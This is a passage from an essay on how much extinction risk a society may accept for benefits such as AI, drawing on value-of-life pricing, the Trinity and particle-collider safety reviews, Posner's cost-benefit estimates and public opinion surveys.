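The government prefers B to A because the difference in risk is too small to count and B yields more consumption. It prefers C to B for the same reason. But it prefers A to C, because the difference in risk between them, 1.2 in a million, is over the limit and survival comes first. Whichever policy it picks, it therefore prefers another.

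It can avoid going round in circles by measuring every policy against the safest one. A and B then pass, C fails, and the government chooses B. (For repeated launches, the limit also has to cover their combined risk, since small risks add up.)

But this repair makes the implied value of a life jump at the limit by an amount that is hard to believe. If the government ignores a risk of 0.9 in a million, it will accept that risk to give each person one dollar. For eight billion people, this means 7,200 expected deaths at a price of about $1.1 million each, far below the usual VSL. At 1.1 in a million, it will refuse even $200,000 per person, which implies a price of more than $180 billion per death.

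The government would do better to weigh small risks against their benefits in the ordinary way, and to give survival priority only when a risk exceeds the limit. This keeps it from accepting 7,200 expected deaths for a few dollars. But it also puts a price on lives again below the limit, so the government can no longer claim that survival never has a price.

### Choosing without a price in mind

A judge may have to throw out a murderer's confession because the police beat him to get it. If he goes free and kills again, an observer could calculate how many lives the judge gave up to discourage police violence. But the judge asked whether the police had obtained the confession lawfully, and didn't compare those lives with anything.

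People who reject the plain case because of a right can say the same. They asked whether the company was entitled to put everyone at risk and decided that it wasn't. An economist may fairly answer that the price describes what the choice gave up, not what anyone was thinking. The losses are real whatever the motive.

The price still describes such a person's values poorly. Suppose she refuses a 1% risk for a gain of $200,000 because nobody has asked the people affected. The observer concludes that she values each life at $20 million or more. If everyone then freely agrees to the same risk for the same money and she withdraws her objection, the observer has to conclude that she values each life at $20 million or less. Unless her price was exactly $20 million, it must have changed between the two answers. It is much more natural to think that she changed her answer because the people affected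 had consented, and that she valued their lives the same throughout.

Economists can account for this by putting a separate price on consent. They can do the same for anything else a person cares about, and with enough extra terms some set of prices will fit almost any choice. But the price implied by her refusal then covers both lives and rights, so comparing it with a VSL of $10 million would no longer show that she is too cautious. VSL estimates from dangerous jobs come from workers who at least took the job, even if some had little choice, so they don't measure the value of avoiding a risk that somebody else imposes.

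A rule also makes some kinds of inconsistency harmless. A regulator whose only aim is to save lives should worry if it pays $2.8 million for a year of life in one programme and $19,000 in another. But if it enforces a right not to be poisoned, its costs will vary with how hard each poisoner is to stop, just as the police spend more to solve some murders than others. The regulator should still find out what its rules cost, in lives as well as money, because it is easy to overlook people like Schelling's hospital patients or those whom a banned AI might have cured.

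### Whose price it is

Every choice about whether to launch a risky technology gives something up, and opponents of launching can't avoid this by calling life priceless. If a launch would have saved 100 million people from dying in poverty, a government that forbids it must be able to justify the ban to those people, and it can't do so just by saying that it never compared their lives with anything.

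However, the economists' reply doesn't show that Jones's planner has the right price. A reckless launch and an overcautious ban both imply a price for lives, so we can't judge which choice is better from the fact that it implies one. An economist who criticises someone for acting as if a life were worth $127 million needs a separate argument that it is worth less.

Economists have also disagreed about whose price to use. When Carlson studied pilots, he took the price from the Air Force's commanders, knowing that many of them had been pilots and identified with the crews. If we used his method on an AI launch, we would learn what the company thinks everyone else's life is worth. Schelling instead asked "Worth to whom?" and answered that the price should come from the people who may die. For AI that means everyone, and a millionaire with little to gain will set a much higher price than someone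 who can't afford medicine.

In 2003 an outcry in Congress forced the US Environmental Protection Agency to back down after it gave the lives of elderly people a lower monetary value because they had fewer years left. Critics called this the "senior death discount", while economists complained that politicians had interfered with rational policy. Banzhaf cites a response by the sociologist Marion Fourcade, who argued that economists are only one voice in such debates and that the public may reject a money value as demeaning. The episode supports economists in one respect, since people could object only because the agency had stated its price. But it also shows that the public can reject a price even when it is consistent.

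Even if everyone accepted a price, that wouldn't settle who may act on it, just as a good price doesn't entitle someone to sell a neighbour's house. So a company accused of having no right to risk everyone's life can't defend itself by pointing out that its critics put a price on lives too.

Charles Hitch and Roland McKean, two economists at RAND, thought no existing method gave a generally valid value for human life. They suggested that an analyst could avoid choosing a value by working out the cheapest plan for each number of lives lost and leaving officials to choose among the plans. A regulator could do this for AI by publishing the expected deaths and likely gains at each level of risk, along with what would be lost by delaying. An elected body would still imply a price when it chose a level, but voters could see what they were giving up and remove the people who had chosen it.

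## How institutions and the public have treated such risks

Physicists have had to decide at least three times whether to run an experiment that someone had suggested might destroy the world, and each time they ran it. None of them thought of this as trading a risk of extinction for consumption, but they had to settle how small a risk was acceptable and who should make that judgment.

### The first atomic bomb

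In 1942 about eight physicists were working on the atomic bomb in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether this would release enough energy to sustain the reaction until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theoretical work, did the calculation and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely". Bethe told the story to Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

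Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the question properly at Los Alamos. The report compared the energy burning nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Where its three authors were unsure, they chose the more dangerous assumption, and the calculated losses were still larger. The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds their argument convincing. He notes that they left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and that they had few experiments to go on, so they ended by calling for further work.

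Häggström presents the report's closing caveat as a warning the project ignored. This is doubtful because he cites the report as a 1946 document, and the Trinity test took place in July 1945. Bethe remembered the question as settled before the test, so the physicists had presumably done the main calculations by then, but they may not have written down the caveat until afterwards. On the day of the test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe said the possibility never crossed his mind, and that he worried only about a component he had helped to design.

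Bethe thought there was no risk of ending the world, so he wasn't accepting a small one. Compton is the only person said to have set a limit, and the story comes from one magazine article, an interview with him that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck reported that Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance of disaster below three in a million. The answer supposedly came out slightly lower. Horgan, who relies on a retelling from 1975, gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent cites Buck's article and gives three in a million, so the smaller figure is probably a slip.

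It is harder to tell whether Compton said this. Kent thinks he did, because Compton never corrected Buck and had every reason to if she had made him sound reckless. But Compton died only three years later, so his silence is fairly weak evidence. Bethe gave two conflicting explanations. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he told Kent, through a colleague, that Compton had made up the number "off the top of his head", in which case Buck may have understood him correctly. Bethe also said that Compton had never seen the calculations, and Kent found nothing in the Konopinski report that anyone could use to derive a probability.

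The story is therefore reasonable evidence that Compton was still worried years later, but it is poor evidence that anyone applied a limit of three in a million in 1945. If he did apply it, he was willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths, given a world population of 2.3 billion. Buck also quoted him as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. That sounds like lexical priority for survival, which is inconsistent with any limit above zero.

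The reason for taking the risk was to build the bomb before Hitler did, which is a much better reason than higher consumption. But Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, so most of that benefit was gone by the time anyone took the risk. The project was also secret, so nobody outside it could object.

### Two accelerators

Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, describes a safety review at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in the 1970s. Physicists there were smashing atomic nuclei together in an accelerator called the Bevalac. Theorists had suggested that such collisions might create a superdense form of matter, and a few people wondered whether it would absorb everything around it until it had consumed the Earth. Bernard Harvey, an associate director of the laboratory, formed a committee and served on it himself. The committee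 met in private for a day and a half in January 1978 and agreed unanimously that this would not happen, partly because cosmic rays had been striking the Moon at similar energies for billions of years without destroying it.

The committee's position paper is about a page long. It doesn't state an acceptable level of risk or discuss what the experiments were worth. Years later, when Kapusta asked the laboratory director's office for a copy, the staff could find no record of it.

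In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island prepared to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a reader of *Scientific American* asked whether the collider might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it would not, but he mentioned a speculative possibility that it might produce "strangelets", tiny lumps of matter containing strange quarks. He added that a disaster was not plausible. The magazine printed the exchange in its July issue, and the same month *The Sunday Times* ran an article headed "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

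A strangelet would be dangerous only if it were stable and negatively charged. It would then attract ordinary nuclei, convert them into more strange matter, and keep growing. Parson (2007) says in *The Big One* that this would shrink the Earth to a sphere about 100 metres across, though most experts think each step is very unlikely.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to investigate. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), they finished by the end of September 1999 and saw no need for a delay, which might have benefited the rival European laboratory, CERN. In the published version, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, they concluded that established physical laws "firmly excluded" a catastrophe. In case the theory was wrong, they also used the Moon's survival to work out how large the risk could be. A separate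 team at CERN did the same with the observed rate of exploding stars.

Kent multiplied these limits by the six billion people then alive.

| Source of the limit | Highest risk over ten years | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|
| Brookhaven team, least cautious assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
| CERN team, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Brookhaven team, more cautious | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
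| Brookhaven team, most cautious | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

The CERN team called its result "safe and stringent". The Brookhaven physicists' first draft had limits ten times weaker than those in the table. They still wrote that the two more cautious limits left "a comfortable margin of error", although one allowed a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. The physicists removed the phrase after Kent objected, and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider partly based on the first draft. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to that draft.

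These figures are upper limits, not estimates, and the true risk may well be zero. The leader of the CERN team called it "absurd" to multiply such a limit by the world's population. But Kent was asking whether the limit would be reassuring without the theoretical arguments, not claiming that the collider would kill 120 people on average. He argued that officials would never let the collider run if they knew it would kill exactly 120 members of the public, so they shouldn't be content with a risk that might be equally bad. Jones's planner would have to agree that the two are equally bad, and someone who thinks extinction is worse than the deaths it consists of would consider the risk worse.

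Kent's own standard was much stricter. British radiation rules for nuclear waste limited some risks to one in a million per year, for events that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Allowing the same number of expected deaths from an event that could kill everyone gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent then included future people. If ten billion people are alive at any time over the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁷ lives, which lowers the limit to about 10⁻²² per year.

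A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year would be hard to justify as a price. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, that yearly risk to six billion people costs about $60 a year, so any experiment worth more than that would pass a cost-benefit test. Kent concedes that weighing benefits might give a less strict limit and that counting future lives is controversial. He also argues, more practically, that Brookhaven could almost certainly have lowered its bounds on the risk a great deal before running the collider at full strength, through more theoretical work and perhaps some cautious early experiments. He accepts that such caution has drawbacks and may delay some research.

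Some people at Brookhaven and CERN discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test". In one version, a new risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from a large asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. Kent replies that everyone alive will die within about 120 years, but that this wouldn't excuse an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year. The test is also weaker than Aaronson's defence of his 2%, because he hopes AI would protect us from other dangers, while a collider wouldn't protect us from asteroids.

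### Who should have decided

Brookhaven's standard came from four physicists the laboratory had chosen. The judge and law professor Richard Posner objected to this in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, because he thought they had strong reasons to want the experiments to go ahead. He proposed a federal board with the power to forbid research that posed an undue risk to human survival. He also cited the physicist Francesco Calogero's suggestion that one team should try to assess the danger objectively and another should try to prove it was real.

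Kapusta defends the committee. It had two experimentalists and two theorists, they had not worked together before, as far as he knew, and physicists enjoy finding mistakes in each other's work. This is some protection against a careless calculation. It is less protection against a shared wish to see the collider run, which four independent physicists could easily have. Kapusta himself grants that it makes good sense to a layperson to hear two opposing sides, and that the CERN team found a gap in the argument from the Moon. (A strangelet made on the Moon's surface might break up in a further collision before it could grow.)

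Neither team weighed the risk against the benefits of the research. They argued to the public that the risk was negligible, and if that was true, they didn't need to weigh it. Kent points out that calling a risk negligible is different from calling it worth taking, and that benefits can support only the second claim.

### Posner's price for the Earth

Posner estimated the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. According to Parson, who reviewed Posner's book for an economics journal, Posner took six billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and multiplied by $50,000 a life.

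Posner's figure of $50,000 per life is surprisingly low. He accepted the usual value of a few million dollars for ordinary risks, but thought it should be about a hundred times lower for risks below one in a million, because people tend to ignore them. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive. Even when the value of a life stays the same, people pay less to avoid a smaller risk, so Posner's discount lowers the amount a second time.

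The discount also has the odd result that the death of a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as the death of everyone. Posner priced an asteroid strike that kills 1.5 billion people at $3 quadrillion, valuing each life at $2 million because the strike's probability is above one in a million.

For the collider, he initially put the benefits at $250 million a year, which left a gain of $400 million in today's money after subtracting the cost of building and running it. He then assumed a one-in-ten-million chance each year that it would destroy the Earth. Valuing that loss at $600 trillion gives an expected cost of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over ten years with future costs discounted at 3%. This exceeds the gain by about $100 million, so the collider fails the cost-benefit test.

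Parson shows how easily this changes:

- If the benefits are $200 million a year, the collider isn't worth building even if it is perfectly safe.
- If the yearly risk is one in 500 million, the CERN team's limit, its cost falls to $10 million and the collider passes comfortably.
- If each life is worth the usual few million dollars, the cost of the risk rises by a factor of 40 to 100, to between $20 billion and $50 billion, and the collider fails badly.

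Posner later suggested that the collider's true benefits might be close to zero. Parson concludes that people are unlikely to decide such a question with this kind of calculation, and would mostly use the numbers to defend a choice they had already made between caution and the pursuit of knowledge. That seems right about the collider, where the risk may be zero and almost all the benefit is knowledge, which nobody knows how to price. Jones's calculations are less fragile in one way, because his benefits are consumption and longer life, which economists can at least try to value.

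Economists usually infer the price of a life from people's choices, but Posner assumed a price and inferred a probability. In the early 2000s, about $4 million a year went to tracking asteroids. Dividing this by the $3 quadrillion cost of the smaller strike implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 750 million, but the actual chance was about 1 in 250,000. Posner concluded that governments should spend more. Parson agrees about asteroids but warns that the method ignores how much the spending reduces the risk, since a terrible risk that nobody can reduce justifies no spending.

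Posner also doubted that making rich countries richer would add much to human welfare, so he thought it would rarely justify a greater risk of catastrophe. He used no formal model, but his view is close to what Jones found with γ at 2 or more.

### Outrage at the comparison

Officials who openly weigh lives against money may anger the public. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied this reaction in a 2000 paper, *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. In one experiment, some participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. Others read a version in which he could save only one of two sick children.

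When Robert had to choose between two children's lives, people thought better of him if he found the decision hard and took a long time over it. When he had to choose between the boy and the money, they thought worse of him for taking a long time, even if he saved the boy, because he had seriously considered the trade. Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, one that sets a sacred value, such as a life, against an ordinary one, such as money.

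This may help to explain why the case for the Brookhaven collider was that the risk was negligible, and never that it was worth taking. A director who says there is no danger has nothing to trade, but one who says that new physics is worth a small chance of killing everyone sounds much worse than Robert. (The physicists also sincerely believed that there was no danger, so we don't need the taboo to explain what they said.)

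The outrage is a poor guide to which choice is better, because the hospital could have spent the $1 million on better equipment and on attracting good doctors, which would probably have saved other patients. If the researchers had described those patients instead of the money, the decision would have looked more like a choice between two children. The plain case is ambiguous in the same way, since "fivefold consumption" sounds like money but means medicine for some families.

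### Whether people find extinction uniquely bad

Kent wondered whether most people would think it far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die, and said that too few people had discussed the question to know. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber put a version of it to 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They adapted Parfit's comparison of peace with two wars, asking whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity, or between the 80% catastrophe and one that kills everyone. They counted participants who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

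Only a minority did so when they read the plain version, but the share changed a great deal with the wording.

| Version of the question | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Plain version | 23% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% |
| People become unable to have children, and nobody is killed | 47% |
| Reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors would go on to build a far better world | 77% |

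The researchers concluded that people usually think about the immediate deaths and suffering and forget the future. The third row supports this, because the share doubles when nobody dies early.

The first row doesn't show that most people agree with Jones and count extinction as no worse than the sum of its deaths. If *D* is the badness of everyone's death and *E* is any further loss, the first difference is 0.8*D* and the second is 0.2*D* + *E*, so the second is greater only if *E* is more than 0.6*D*. A person could think extinction was 1.5 times as bad as all the deaths in it and still give the majority's answer.

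People care more about extinction when the future they would lose is a wonderful one (last row), and AI companies promise such a future. Someone who believes the promise has more reason both to take the gamble and to fear extinction.

A reminder gets people to think about more of what matters, but it also reveals what the researcher thinks is important, so their answers afterward aren't necessarily more trustworthy. Another researcher could have reminded them of the suffering instead. The percentages show how much wording changes people's answers, but we need an argument like Parfit's or Frick's to decide which answer is correct.

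### What polls on AI can measure

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll of about 2,000 American adults, 64% thought superhuman AI should either wait until it was proven safe and controllable or never be built. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development.

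These are large majorities for caution, though the two questions differ. A person who worries about stolen medical records and has never thought about extinction could easily be among the 80%. The 64% is closer to our subject, but it doesn't show how much extinction risk people would accept. Someone who wants AI "proven safe" might mean a risk of exactly zero, which even Amodei says nobody can achieve, or might accept AI that is as safe as an airliner. The group that would never build it could include people who reject any risk, think the benefits are small, or just dislike the idea.

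To find a cutoff, a survey would have to describe a specific benefit and ask for the highest risk people would accept in return. Even then, we should be careful with the answers, because surveys used to estimate the VSL show that people respond little to differences between small risks. They may not distinguish well between a 0.1% and a 0.01% chance of extinction. The question would also have to say whether everyone had agreed to the gamble, because some people object to the risk itself and others object to a company imposing it.

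Polls can still undermine a company's claim to public support. If most people want superintelligence delayed, they haven't consented to its launch. But they could be wrong to want a delay, for instance if it would lead to many deaths without making AI safer. Likewise, Kent found no sign that Buck's readers in 1959 objected to a three-in-a-million chance of burning the atmosphere, but that doesn't show the risk was acceptable.
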